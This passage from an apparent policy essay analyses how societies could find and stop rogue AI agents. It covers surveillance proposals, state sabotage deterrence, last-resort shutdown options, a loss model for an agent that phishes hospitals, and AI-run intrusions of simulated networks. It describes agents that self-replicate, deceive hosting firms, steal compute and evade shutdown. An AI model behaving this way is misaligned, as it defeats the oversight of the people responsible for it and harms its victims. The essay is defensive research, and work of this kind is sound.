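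Bostrom calls the people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". Punishment can't deter them. If a single person can cause the disaster, cutting their number from 1,000 to 500 still leaves 500 people who could do it, and he thinks halving the group might reduce the risk from easily used weapons by only 5% or 10%. Secrecy and controls on materials aren't general solutions either, because people rediscover secrets and the materials may be everywhere. He concludes that states would need to watch their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction.

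To show what this could involve, he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyzes the recordings and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch a drone or the police. He estimates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global output.

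He accepts much of the objection that such surveillance would be terrible to live under. He says it could protect dictators from rebellion, help an intolerant majority impose its views and make people afraid to be different. He explicitly declines to judge whether the benefits outweigh these harms.

Other critics doubt that the danger is great enough to justify the system. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that continued technological development isn't inevitable. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance. Bostrom replies that even a few people who want to cause a catastrophe are enough. One in a million would be about 8,000 worldwide.

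He answers critics who would wait for a clear danger by arguing that a reliable surveillance system would take years to build, whereas somebody might publish a way of misusing a new discovery with only hours or days of warning. He suggests that states could build the system early and leave most of it switched off. The worry about power that outlives an emergency is strongest here, because the power would also exist before the emergency. He concedes that even a standby system might make oppression more likely. He also says that his argument supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, but that limit on the argument wouldn't stop a later government from using the cameras for something else.

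The argument needs to be adapted for AI agents. The Panopticon would monitor online activity by recording what people type and see on their screens, but an agent on a rented server does not type on a keyboard that could be filmed. Detecting agents would require monitoring cloud companies, networks or chips. That may be less intrusive than filming everyone at home, but it could still expose customers' private data.

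Bostrom's case for near-perfect interception also applies only where a single successful attack would be intolerable. For harm that builds up slowly, such as pollution, he says authorities can hold people responsible afterward and tolerate a few who get away with it. The hospital agent's thefts are closer to pollution. They are serious, but they don't justify recording everybody's conversations. An agent that could start a pandemic would be closer to his nuclear example. In one respect it would be worse than he assumes, because a single malicious person could launch many agents, so the number of attackers would no longer depend on how many people wanted a catastrophe.

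### Byrnes's uneven contest

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is concerned about losing control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most intellectual work. In a passage from his series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, which Max Ra quoted in a comment on the series, Byrnes argues that out-of-control AGIs would have advantages over the well-behaved ones that many people hope will stop them. Out-of-control AGIs could steal resources, deceive people and cause wars, pandemics or blackouts, and they wouldn't have to coordinate different human actors.

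Suppose a hospital buys a defensive AI that is as capable as the agent attacking it. The agent can get more computing power by breaking into a stranger's computer, but the hospital's AI has to ask the hospital to pay for more. The agent can also lie to the company that hosts it. If the hospital's AI finds out where the agent is running, it has to persuade that company, and perhaps a court, to act.

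*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* makes the legal part of this argument more explicit. An AI that does what its law-abiding owners want has to obey the law, which may not allow "good AI" to stop "bad AI". Breaking the law to do so could provoke a public backlash.

Governments can reduce the legal handicap by giving some defenders special powers, as they already do with the police, but that would bring back the worry about who controls those powers afterward. Defenders may not have a resource handicap at all. An agent that has to steal its computing power may have much less of it than a defender with access to whole data centers, so the defender could have the advantage even if the agent can cheat.

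### Deterrence between states

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) focus mainly on rival governments. They expect states to race for superintelligence. A state that loses control of its AI endangers everyone, and one that keeps control could dominate its rivals, so the rivals have a reason to sabotage the project in either case.

Hendrycks and his coauthors call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear states don't attack one another because all would be destroyed. States could sabotage a project by secretly degrading a model's training, launching cyberattacks or, at the extreme, bombing data centers, but they wouldn't have to if the threat worked. Because Hendrycks and his coauthors consider sabotage relatively easy, they believe the leading AI powers are already in this position.

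MAIM involves stopping an AI project while people still control it. Bombing the data center that trained an AI would do little about copies that had already escaped. In Bernardi and colleagues' terms, MAIM is closer to a development intervention that one country forces on another than to adaptation.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose keeping dangerous capabilities out of terrorists' hands, an approach they call nonproliferation. Governments would track advanced AI chips and stop smugglers, developers would protect their models' weights from theft, and AI companies would detect and block malicious use, much as DNA suppliers can refuse orders for known pathogens. These are mostly diffusion interventions, although seizing smuggled chips is also interdiction.

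The main objection to MAIM is that sabotage could start a war. A government might mistake an ordinary data center for a superintelligence project, or blame a rival for an accidental fire. RAND Europe's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the UK Foreign Office, warns that attacks on military AI systems and critical infrastructure could undermine strategic stability, the condition in which rivals have little reason to strike first. Its subject is wider than MAIM, but attacks on AI projects could cause similar confusion.

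Hendrycks and colleagues mainly reply that states should announce in advance how they would respond to particular actions, place data centers far from cities and share more information with one another about what happens inside them. Each step would make a misunderstanding less likely or reduce deaths from a strike. But Hendrycks and colleagues class setting the thresholds, signaling intentions and watching rivals as "wicked" problems, which have no clear test of success and often produce new difficulties. They treat preparing the cyberattacks as a simpler technical problem. This suggests that states may learn how to sabotage AI projects before they learn how to do it without starting a war.

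The two halves of the strategy also conflict somewhat. If a company secures its data center well enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, a rival state may find the center harder to sabotage, which would weaken the deterrent.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest that the United States make the AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter adversaries' AI-enabled weapons, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. A country that could withstand a rival's progress would have less reason to attack the rival's data centers, although this depends on its resilience keeping up with that progress.

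### Vermeer's three last resorts

Vermeer (2025), in the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines whether governments could shut down a rogue AI if everything else failed, as some people assume. He considers only an AI that is spreading around the world, or is likely to, and that poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to people and to the US government. He limits the options to those that could work worldwide and that the United States could use alone and at short notice. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to data centers, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI.

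One option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the Earth. This produces an electromagnetic pulse that creates sudden high voltages in wires. At full strength, the pulse would put 500 volts across a one-centimeter antenna, enough to destroy small components, but a metal-sided building without windows would reduce that to 50 volts. Large data centers may be among the better-shielded buildings, while power lines are exposed. The pulse might therefore leave the AI's computers intact but cut off everybody's electricity, including the AI's unless it had its own supply.

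The number of warheads needed is another problem. Each would strongly affect about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering just a tenth of the Earth's roughly 150 million square kilometers of land would take around 150 explosions. Other nuclear powers would probably see this as the start of a nuclear war and might respond with their own weapons. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would hold, especially on a global scale.

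Another option is to shut down the internet, which could keep copies of the AI from spreading and coordinating. He looks at three ways of doing this:

- The largest networks could stop announcing the routes that data follows between networks. If they all did so at once, most of the internet would become unreachable, but the United States would need control of many foreign companies.
- The root servers of the domain name system, the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, could go offline. Twelve organizations run them, and nine are based in the United States, so this is probably the easiest. Stored copies of the directory would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could skip the directory by using the numerical addresses.
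- Governments could disconnect the buildings where networks join and the cables under the sea. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchange points, along with satellites and private links, so some routes would survive.

None of these would delete the AI. People would have to hunt down the remaining copies without the internet, while banks, hospitals and the emergency services struggled with the same shutdown. An agent dangerous enough to justify shutting down the domain name system could probably cope without it.

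His last option is to fight AI with AI. "Digital vermin" would be programs that copy themselves across computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for the rogue AI on infected machines and delete it. He considers this the most promising of the three options, but it is speculative, and nobody knows whether it would beat a capable opponent.

To defeat a rogue AI, a hunter/killer AI might need as much independence as its target, and people might then lose control of it too. Tighter human control could make it too slow or too predictable. His main reason for hope is that people could give the hunter/killer AI whole data centers to run on, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power.

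A built-in off switch would let people remove digital vermin after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find and use it first. Vermeer therefore treats the switch as optional, because stopping the AI might matter more than cleaning up afterward. Without a switch, the vermin could remain on the world's computers long after the emergency, which raises the same worry as governments keeping emergency powers.

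His paper is a preliminary analysis of published research, with no experiments, and several of its conclusions depend on how intelligent the AI is assumed to be. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater reject the idea that a superintelligent agent would be all but omnipotent, since it would still have to obey the limits of computation and physics. His paper's negative findings also concern only the most extreme measures. He says that where defenders know which machines to target, cutting power to a group of data centers would probably be better than an electromagnetic pulse.

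His paper is therefore less discouraging for advocates of interdiction than it first appears, but they have to act while the agent is still in places they can identify. He recommends that governments and companies agree on their roles before a crisis so that they can respond quickly at local, regional and national levels. If governments and companies wait until an agent has spread around the world, there may be no time to negotiate, and he found that the measures one country could take alone are the least likely to be worthwhile.

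## Where interdiction falls in each scheme

Neither the adaptation framework nor d/acc has a heading for interdiction, but either may still cover it. The hospital agent can serve as a test case. Suppose it is still running on rented servers and sending phishing emails, and the people dealing with it can choose among ten measures. In the terms of Bernardi and colleagues, take the use to be sending the emails, the initial harm to be a break-in to a hospital account, and the impact to be the money, records or treatment that hospitals lose as a result. The American prevention mission does not apply, because nobody suspects terrorism.

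None of the schemes' authors classified this case, so the table applies their definitions to it.

| Measure | Adaptation framework | d/acc | US homeland security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing filters | Defense | Cyber | Protection |
| Staff training | Defense | Nearest to cyber, though it isn't a technology | Protection |
| Network segmentation (one login opens only part of the network) | Remedy | Cyber | Protection or mitigation |
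| Closing the agent's accounts | Diffusion intervention or avoidance | None | Protection |
| Seizing its servers | Mainly avoidance | None | Protection |
| Prosecuting an operator | Avoidance | None; liability is the nearest idea | Protection |
| Hunting for its copies | Avoidance | Cyber on the owner's own machines, otherwise none | Protection |
| Backups | Remedy | Cyber | Protection, response or recovery |
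| Compensation | Remedy | None | Recovery |
| Hardware pause | Capability modification and avoidance | A stopgap outside the four domains | No clear place |

Of these measures, closing accounts, seizing servers, prosecuting an operator and hunting for copies are plainly interdiction. All four fit within the adaptation framework, and they fit under protection in homeland-security doctrine. Only part of one fits within d/acc. The claim that interdiction is missing is therefore wrong about adaptation and mostly right about d/acc.

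### The hard cases

Closing an account can count as either capability modification or adaptation. Bernardi and colleagues class it as a diffusion intervention, a form of capability modification, when a company removes access from customers who break its terms, because those customers lose the AI capability. If the hospital agent reaches its language model through a paid account with an AI company, closing that account is a diffusion intervention. If an email provider closes the address the agent writes from, the agent still has its model, so the closure is avoidance, which is a form of adaptation.

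How a server seizure is classified depends on when it happens. Suppose the police seize the agent's only server, which also hosts its fake login page, after it has sent 600 of the week's 1,000 emails. For the 400 emails it will never send, the seizure is avoidance. For the sent emails that are still unread, it is defense, because their links no longer work. The server may also hold patient records that the agent hasn't sold yet, and keeping them from a buyer is remedy.

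Prosecution counts as avoidance because the threat of punishment discourages harmful use. This classification fits a criminal who launched an agent on purpose much better than an owner who lost control of one. Convicting the owner may make other owners more careful, but his agent can keep sending emails. Prosecuting him helps stop it only if he can tell investigators where it runs or how to switch it off.

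Segmentation is a remedy here because the initial harm is the break-in, but it would be a defense if the initial harm were the theft of patient records.

Backups are hard to place in the homeland-security scheme. They are used only after an attack has succeeded, which suggests recovery. But the *National Preparedness Goal* defines cybersecurity, a protection capability, as protecting electronic systems and "if needed" restoring them. Its response mission also has a target for working with cyber emergency teams on the knock-on effects of an incident. A hospital that restores its records from a backup could therefore fall under recovery, protection or response.

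The hardware pause would slow the development of new models, limit who could run existing ones, and take computing power away from agents already running on industrial chips. Buterin deliberately exempts home computers, so the pause would not affect agents small enough to run on them.

### Scattered through the adaptation framework

Interdiction clearly fits the definition of avoidance. Bernardi and colleagues say that one way to make harmful use harder is to limit "the user's or the AI system's access to key resources." The hospital agent needs servers, money and accounts, which are all resources of this kind.

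Interdiction also appears in two of the worked cases in "Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI." The paper classifies better detection of intruders, which could help states "preemptively identify and neutralise threats," as avoidance, and disempowering harmful AI decision-makers as remedy.

Another part of interdiction falls outside the three categories. In a passage on gathering information, Bernardi and colleagues mention that application providers could give AI agents identifiers, monitor them in real time and log what they do. Anyone searching for a rogue agent would want these records, but the paper proposes them as a way to learn how people use AI and where harm is likely.

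None of the paper's nine closing recommendations is to prepare to find and stop an agent that is already causing harm. The closest is that governments may need to criminalize certain uses. The paper's advice on stopping an attacker is scattered across the definition of avoidance, two worked cases and the passage on information.

The AI decision-makers in the example are also less like a rogue agent than they seem. An AI that has replaced a company's executives holds a position that people gave it, and a government agency knows which company it works for and can order the company to remove it. The hospital agent has no such position, and the agency may not know where it is.

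In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Ross Gruetzemacher distinguishes adversarial loss of control, in which an AI intentionally undermines human control, from accidental loss of control, which has a structural cause. An accidental case could arise if people came to depend on AI so heavily that they couldn't agree to switch it off. He recommends circuit breakers for accidental cases, because the trouble stops once something breaks the connection. These are automatic cutoffs like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. He recommends planned escalation for adversarial cases, because the AI will adapt to each measure.

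Bernardi and colleagues work through a loss-of-control case of the accidental kind, but none in which an agent responds to attempts to stop it. The hospital agent falls between Gruetzemacher's two kinds, since it may have no intention of resisting anyone and still open a new account whenever it loses one.

### Mostly unwanted in d/acc

Buterin deliberately left pursuit out because he wants better defense to make it less necessary. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he also doubted that pursuit could prevent superintelligence. He expected somebody to build it eventually unless a world government could detect and stop every small group experimenting on its own hardware. In his 2025 essay *d/acc*, he quotes Bostrom's scenario of compulsory wearable cameras as an example of extreme central control, and objects that the central authority is often the source of the danger. For example, he says government-funded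 research may have caused the Covid pandemic.

A few measures that act on attackers still appear in the essays. Missile defense, in the physical domain, destroys the attacker's weapon in flight. The 2023 essay also includes a design for a social network that could penalize abusive users without learning who they are. This resembles closing an account and meets both of Buterin's tests, because it stops the abuser without giving anyone a list of names.

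The hardware pause is the large exception. Buterin argues that it could decide whether a runaway superintelligent AI wins "a fast-paced battle against humans trying to stop it." That scenario assumes people are already trying to stop the AI, but *d/acc* does not propose who they would be or what tools they would use.

The case for leaving interdiction out of d/acc is weaker for AI agents than for people, because an agent on a rented server has no privacy to invade, although the hosting company's other customers do. A d/acc funder could consistently pay for software that lets every hospital, university and hosting company search its own machines for rogue agents, but not for software that lets one central body delete programs from anybody's computer, because that would concentrate power.

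### A chain that runs in one direction

One cause of the scattering is that the causal chain runs from development to impact, with each step leading only to the next. This suits cases like a terrorist attack on a power grid or a fake video released before an election, where an analyst can trace one use to its consequences and stop there.

The hospital agent's impact feeds back into its use. Stolen money pays for more servers, which send more emails, and a stolen password lets the agent write from a real hospital address. The paper's adaptation cycle is a loop, but its chain of harm runs in one direction, so an analyst using the chain to follow the agent would have to go back from the last step to the third every week.

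The definitions make this harder to see because they hold earlier steps fixed. If a successful theft pays for next week's emails, a defense that stops the theft also reduces next week's use, but the definition of defense doesn't count that reduction. The value of removing the agent lies almost entirely in later weeks, so someone who follows one week's emails from start to finish will underestimate it.

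### Counting the weeks

With invented numbers, the loss formula gave hospital losses of $500,000 a week. Two more quantities are enough to extend the formula over time. The removal rate, r, is the share of the agent's copies that defenders shut down each week. The growth rate, g, is the number of copies the agent adds each week, as a share of those it already has.

Suppose r is 0.1 and the agent never grows. The hospitals lose $500,000 in the first week, $450,000 in the second and $405,000 in the third, and the shrinking series adds up to $5 million. In general,

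total loss = weekly loss / (r − g)

as long as r is greater than g. The next table shows what happens when the invented rates change.

| Case | Weekly loss at the start | r | g | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal without growth | $500,000 | 0.1 | 0 | $5 million |
| Removal with growth | $500,000 | 0.1 | 0.05 | $10 million |
| Removal rate doubled | $500,000 | 0.2 | 0.05 | $3.3 million |
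| Success rate halved | $250,000 | 0.1 | 0.05 | $5 million |
| Success rate halved, with theft paying for growth | $250,000 | 0.1 | 0.025 | $3.3 million |

Growth of 5% a week sounds modest, but it doubles the total, because it cancels half of what the defenders remove.

Starting from the $10 million case, doubling the removal rate saves only $50,000 in the following week, while halving the success rate saves about $240,000. Over the agent's whole life, however, doubling the removal rate saves $6.7 million and halving the success rate saves $5 million. An analyst who looked at only one pass through the chain would therefore put the money into filters and save less over the agent's life.

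The comparison changes again in the last row, where the agent pays for its new copies out of what it steals. Halving its thefts also halves its growth, so hardening through better filters does as well as doubling the police work.

Starvation matters most when the agent grows faster than responders can remove it. Suppose r is 0.1 and g is 0.12. The agent then grows by 2% a week, the hospitals lose about $45 million in the first year, and the formula gives no total because the losses keep rising. If halving the success rate also cuts g to 0.06, the agent shrinks and the hospitals lose $6.25 million in total. If g stays at 0.12, the hospitals lose half as much in the first year, but the agent keeps growing.

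The model may even understate the effect, because an agent has fixed costs. A copy that keeps $100 a week from its thefts might pay $60 for its server and spend the remaining $40 on expansion. Halving its income would leave it with $50, which doesn't cover the server, so it would go offline without anyone having found it.

All of this depends on how the agent gets its computing power. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 report by the security company Sysdig on "LLMjacking," in which attackers used stolen cloud credentials. An agent that worked this way would pay no rent, so better security at the hospitals would not cut off its computing power, though better security at the cloud companies' customers might.

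### What the formula leaves out

The growth rate is the most speculative number, because it is unclear how well agents can copy themselves. *Ecology of AI Agents* cites a May 2026 paper by Air, Reworr and colleagues, *Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate*, so a growth rate above zero may no longer be hypothetical. But copying themselves in a test doesn't show that agents could grow in number by 5% every week while people try to shut them down.

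Growth probably isn't constant either. *Ecology of AI Agents* links the takeoff of AI agents to a population threshold that arises from collaboration. Animals that depend on one another can have a similar threshold, below which a group dies out by itself. If agents behaved this way, removing copies near the threshold would help more than the formula suggests, since defenders would only have to push the number below it. At the other extreme, an agent that had already attacked every poorly protected hospital would run out of easy targets and slow down.

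The removal rate will vary too. Defenders may find the careless copies first and then struggle to find the rest. Copies that share a payment account could all disappear the day a bank closes it. With one copy, r is a 10% chance of catching it each week. The average loss is still $5 million, but the agent has a 12% chance of still running after 20 weeks, by which time it has cost $10 million.

Some removals may not last. Gruetzemacher separates containment, which halts an incident by cutting off the computers, networks or power that an AI depends on, from threat neutralization, which eliminates the AI. He warns that relaxing containment before neutralization restores the original situation, because an adversarial AI may have left dormant copies on other devices. In the model, if half of the removed copies come back, an r of 0.1 is effectively 0.05. With growth of 0.05, the hospitals would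 lose $500,000 a week indefinitely, even with a team shutting down a tenth of the copies every week.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a more pessimistic view of removal. It describes "rogue replication," in which agents copy themselves, obtain computing power, evade shutdown and keep running after their task ends. Once they have spread across many organizations, no party has the authority to shut them all down, so r could be close to zero. The paper's precautions for organizations that deploy agents include caps on the number of copies and their spending. These caps limit g, but the organization has to set them before anything goes wrong, and an escaped agent may also evade them.

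The formula also ignores the harm interdiction does to others, such as customers who share a seized server. It adds up gradual losses over many weeks, which is the wrong calculation for an agent that might cause a disaster on its first success.

### Whether a brainstorming aid needs repair

This criticism could be called unfair, since neither Bernardi and colleagues nor Buterin promised a complete catalog of defenses. Bernardi and colleagues say that their worked cases illustrate how the framework might "aid brainstorming," and that a proper treatment of each would need far more detail. Buterin offered a program for deciding what to build.

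The reply works fairly well for the adaptation framework. A group that took the definition of avoidance seriously and asked what resources the hospital agent needs would soon identify servers and bank accounts. It works less well for d/acc, where a group that went through the four domains would come up with better filters and logins, and perhaps a scanner for the hospital's own machines, but would not provide anyone to switch off the agent.

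People also put brainstorming aids to other uses. Gandhi and colleagues chose what to measure partly from hypotheses about the causal chains that lead to shocks, and cite Bernardi and colleagues among those working out such chains for AI. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* then adapted the result to judge companies. Each step brings the scheme closer to being used to decide who gets credit or money. The company version does check for emergency shutdown obligations, so people who build on these schemes can add interdiction if they think of it, but a heading for it would make them more likely to do so.

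### A fourth category or a second axis

One fix is to add a fourth category, which could be called removal, to avoidance, defense and remedy. Like the other three, it would have a conditional definition. Given that an actor or agent has begun a harmful use, removal reduces the expected extent of further harmful use by that actor or agent. On a diagram, it would block an arrow running from impact back to use.

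There is precedent for this. Gruetzemacher puts containment and threat neutralization under "response" and keeps recovery as a separate step. He notes that this closely follows a standard US guide to computer-security incidents, which groups containment, eradication and recovery in one phase. Security teams have therefore had terms for removing an intruder for years. Gruetzemacher's scheme covers only catastrophes, which are far more severe than the hospital agent case, but the division would work just as well for small cases.

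The drawback is that some measures now classed as avoidance would become removal. Seizing the agent's server would be reclassified, while a law that discourages other people from launching agents would remain avoidance. Some cases would be hard to place. Shutting down an agent an hour before its first email would count as avoidance because the harmful use had not begun, but the same action after that email would count as removal. Jailing an operator would count as both, since it stops him and deters others.

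The other repair keeps the existing categories and also sorts measures by whether they act on the target or the attacker. This splits each stage of the adaptation framework in two. For avoidance, hiding staff contact details acts on the target and closing the agent's email accounts acts on the attacker. For defense, the pair could be a phishing filter and taking down the fake login page after the emails have gone out. For remedy, it could be backups and freezing the stolen money before the agent spends it. Freezing the money also slows the agent's growth, an effect outside the usual meaning of "remedy".

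This second axis is the smaller change, and it works for all three schemes. In d/acc, it would show that nearly all the cyber measures are on the target's side, and a funder could then decide whether to agree with Buterin that it should stay that way. In the *National Preparedness Goal*, it would separate the cybersecurity entry's two targets, security standards and operations against malicious actors.

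This classification wouldn't help anyone decide how much to spend on each side, because that requires estimates of removal and growth. It also wouldn't cover every measure. A hardware pause, for example, affects everybody's machines, and most of their owners are neither targets nor attackers.

A stolen machine would be the awkward case. Suppose the agent has broken into a small clinic and sends its emails from the clinic's computer. Disconnecting that computer is interdiction because it stops a copy of the agent, but the clinic is one of the agent's victims and may need the computer to treat patients. The disconnection should still be classified as a measure against the attacker, and the clinic should be compensated.

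## Whether hardening alone can keep up with attackers

The lack of a heading for interdiction would matter little if hardening alone kept attackers out, because nobody would need to hunt down agents that couldn't break into a hospital. The best evidence on whether it does comes from simulated computer networks, where researchers can let an AI attack and count how often it gets in. The evidence is less direct in the other three d/acc domains.

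### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds practice networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, takes an attacker through 32 steps, from a foothold in a company's network to full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 the Anthropic model became the first to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version had finished it in six of ten.

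These results show little about hardening, because The Last Ones is an easy target. It has no defensive software and nobody defending it, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. The attempts show that a model can carry out a long intrusion, but not that it can do so against an organization that takes security seriously.

AISI then built Zero Energy, a range with stronger security and no planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a fictional company that does sensitive research and keeps its office, management and research systems apart. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, the network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and protective software runs on the computers. The attacking models started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to recover the scrambled form of the administrator's password for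 the research systems.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

Zero Energy is close to a test of hardening alone, because its protective software could block some actions automatically but no person or AI was there to notice an intruder and cut it off. Hardening failed, although the network was weaker than its designers intended. A misconfigured router let the models pose as machines inside the network. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest patches. A better-configured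 copy might have held out longer, but AISI expects that a bigger budget or a human guiding the model would improve the attacks.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the range's security, said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, or that it could evade a capable security team.

Other evidence suggests that AI attackers would leave signs a security team could notice. In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six AI systems on eight simulated company networks containing 156 machines. Some networks had honeypots, decoy machines that exist only to catch intruders. The best system, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software, solved 31.7% of the tasks that start inside a network, or 46.3% with more concrete hints. The systems rewrote their attack code to get past defenses on individual machines, the kind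 of adaptation static defenses handle worst. But they also triggered honeypots and left warning signs.

The models in that test were older than the ones that solved Zero Energy, and the tasks were different, so the two results can't be combined into a trend. They also don't show how well an agent could avoid detection if it had a reason to. An intruder that needs 15 hours gives an alert team time to act, but an agent that expected to be watched might take a week and make less noise.

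Li and Zhu (2025), in *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, argue that defenders should plan for intruders who get in. In their design, defensive AI monitors the network and chooses between immediately isolating a compromised machine, which alerts the attacker, and leaving it running under watch to learn what the attacker wants. They support this with game theory and case studies. This is interdiction on the defender's own premises, which Zero Energy lacked.

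### Finding flaws and installing the fixes

AI helps defenders too, most obviously by finding flaws in software before attackers do. Whether this is enough depends on how many of those flaws defenders fix. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large program has 1,000 flaws and an attacker finds ten of them at random. If the defender has fixed half of the flaws, the chance that all ten are already fixed is about 0.1%. If the defender has fixed 90%, the chance is about 35%, and at 99% it is about 90%.

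If the number of flaws in a piece of software stayed constant, almost all the benefit of fixing them would come at the end, when few were left. This is the intuition behind a result by Garfinkel and Dafoe, which Murphy and Stone (2025) summarize in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*. When both sides invest little, extra investment tends to help attackers, and when both invest a lot, it tends to help defenders. In practice, software keeps changing, so the number of flaws doesn't stay constant.

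Some evidence suggests that AI is moving large companies toward the better end. In April 2026 Anthropic gave 13 big US firms, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, early access to Mythos Preview to look for flaws. A paper compared them with 267 Chinese technology firms that had no access, according to a summary reproduced in Mediafax's Romanian news report *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws, or roughly 36 extra per firm each month on a base of 29. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the gain was only about 40%. Anthropic chose the 13, so they may have been improving faster anyway, and the paper counts flaws disclosed, not attacks prevented.

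AISI staff spent two weeks using AI models to search a test copy of their own research platform for configuration mistakes. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. This is a useful case study, but AISI has unusually skilled staff and early access to good models.

A fix protects an organization only once it is installed. Suppose a hospital buys software from ten firms that each disclose 29 flaws a month, and its staff can deal with 400 a month, so they easily keep up with the total of 290. If the firms disclose 120% more, about 640 a month, the backlog grows by about 240 every month. If the true increase is 40%, the total is about 406 and the staff almost keep up. This example exaggerates the problem, because real updates often fix many flaws at once and most flaws never matter to a given hospital. But better discovery can still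 leave an organization that is slow to install fixes worse off, since each disclosure also shows attackers where to look.

Murphy and Stone call such organizations "trailing-edge". They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor login. Software makers are much quicker to write fixes. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws, says 96.9% of the issues it reported were fixed within its 90-day deadline or an extension. So AI that writes fixes faster speeds up a step that was not holding most organizations back.

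An organization can know about a fix and still fail to install it everywhere, as happened at Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. In March 2017 the makers of a piece of web software announced a serious flaw. The Department of Homeland Security alerted Equifax, whose staff began patching but missed one old application. Attackers got in through it that May and took records on about 148 million Americans before Equifax shut the application down at the end of July. An audit years earlier had recommended automated patching and a reliable inventory of the company's machines.

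Murphy and Stone accept that AI could have found the forgotten application. They expect defenders to gain in the long run, as AI checks new code before anyone uses it. They worry about the meantime, because every company has a different mix of old systems, and fitting new tools to them takes money and staff.

They also think, as Sulmeyer does, that a shortage of expert attackers has protected many of these companies. AI makes attempts cheap. At $168 a run, an attacker who earned $50,000 from each success would cover the computing bill with one success in about 300 attempts. This calculation leaves out the attacker's other costs, and the price comes from a model whose public version has safeguards, but it suggests that obscurity will protect fewer targets.

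The paper dates from August 2025, before any of the models in AISI's 2026 tests, and later events fit it reasonably well. In October 2026 there was a wave of critical flaw disclosures that some people called "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cites reports that cyber responders were strained, which he takes as a sign that the system was working. He may be right, but this is one commentator's reading a few days after the event.

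### Biology: a trial of attackers and slower defenses

The most careful experiment in biology measured how much AI helps attackers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026) describes a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use AI models, and the rest could use only the internet.

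Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have had any effect from cutting novices' success rate by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

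The study can't show what 2026 models would do, or how much they would help a trained biologist. Its participants also followed a set of tasks, whereas a real attacker could switch to an easier pathogen or pay someone with experience.

Restrictions on the models may not last either. AISI reported in October 2026 that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models (models whose weights anyone can download) was an effective safeguard but might not survive if users trained the models further. If it failed, society would have to rely on detecting outbreaks, cleaning the air and making vaccines quickly.

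These defenses depend on each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that health officials detect a new virus at 100 cases and have a vaccine 100 days later. If cases double every three days, the virus will reach practically everyone before the vaccine is ready. If clean air and other measures slow the doubling to every ten days, there will be about 100,000 cases by then. Detecting the virus ten days sooner would cut that to about 50,000.

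The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, aims to have vaccines ready within a hundred days. Covid vaccines set a record at about eleven months, measured from the publication of the virus's genome to the first authorization of a vaccine that had completed large trials. In a room-sized laboratory chamber, lamps emitting far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light, cut airborne bacteria by about 98%, but equipping a country's schools, offices and buses would be much harder. Detection is patchy too, because most wastewater monitoring looks for a list of known pathogens and would miss a newly designed one.

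Biological hardening is more durable than cyber hardening in the short run, because a virus can't study an air filter and plan a way around it, as an AI agent can with a login page. But the person or AI designing the virus can still plan, and could choose one that spreads through food or insects, which air filters don't stop.

### Information: strong persuaders and slow corrections

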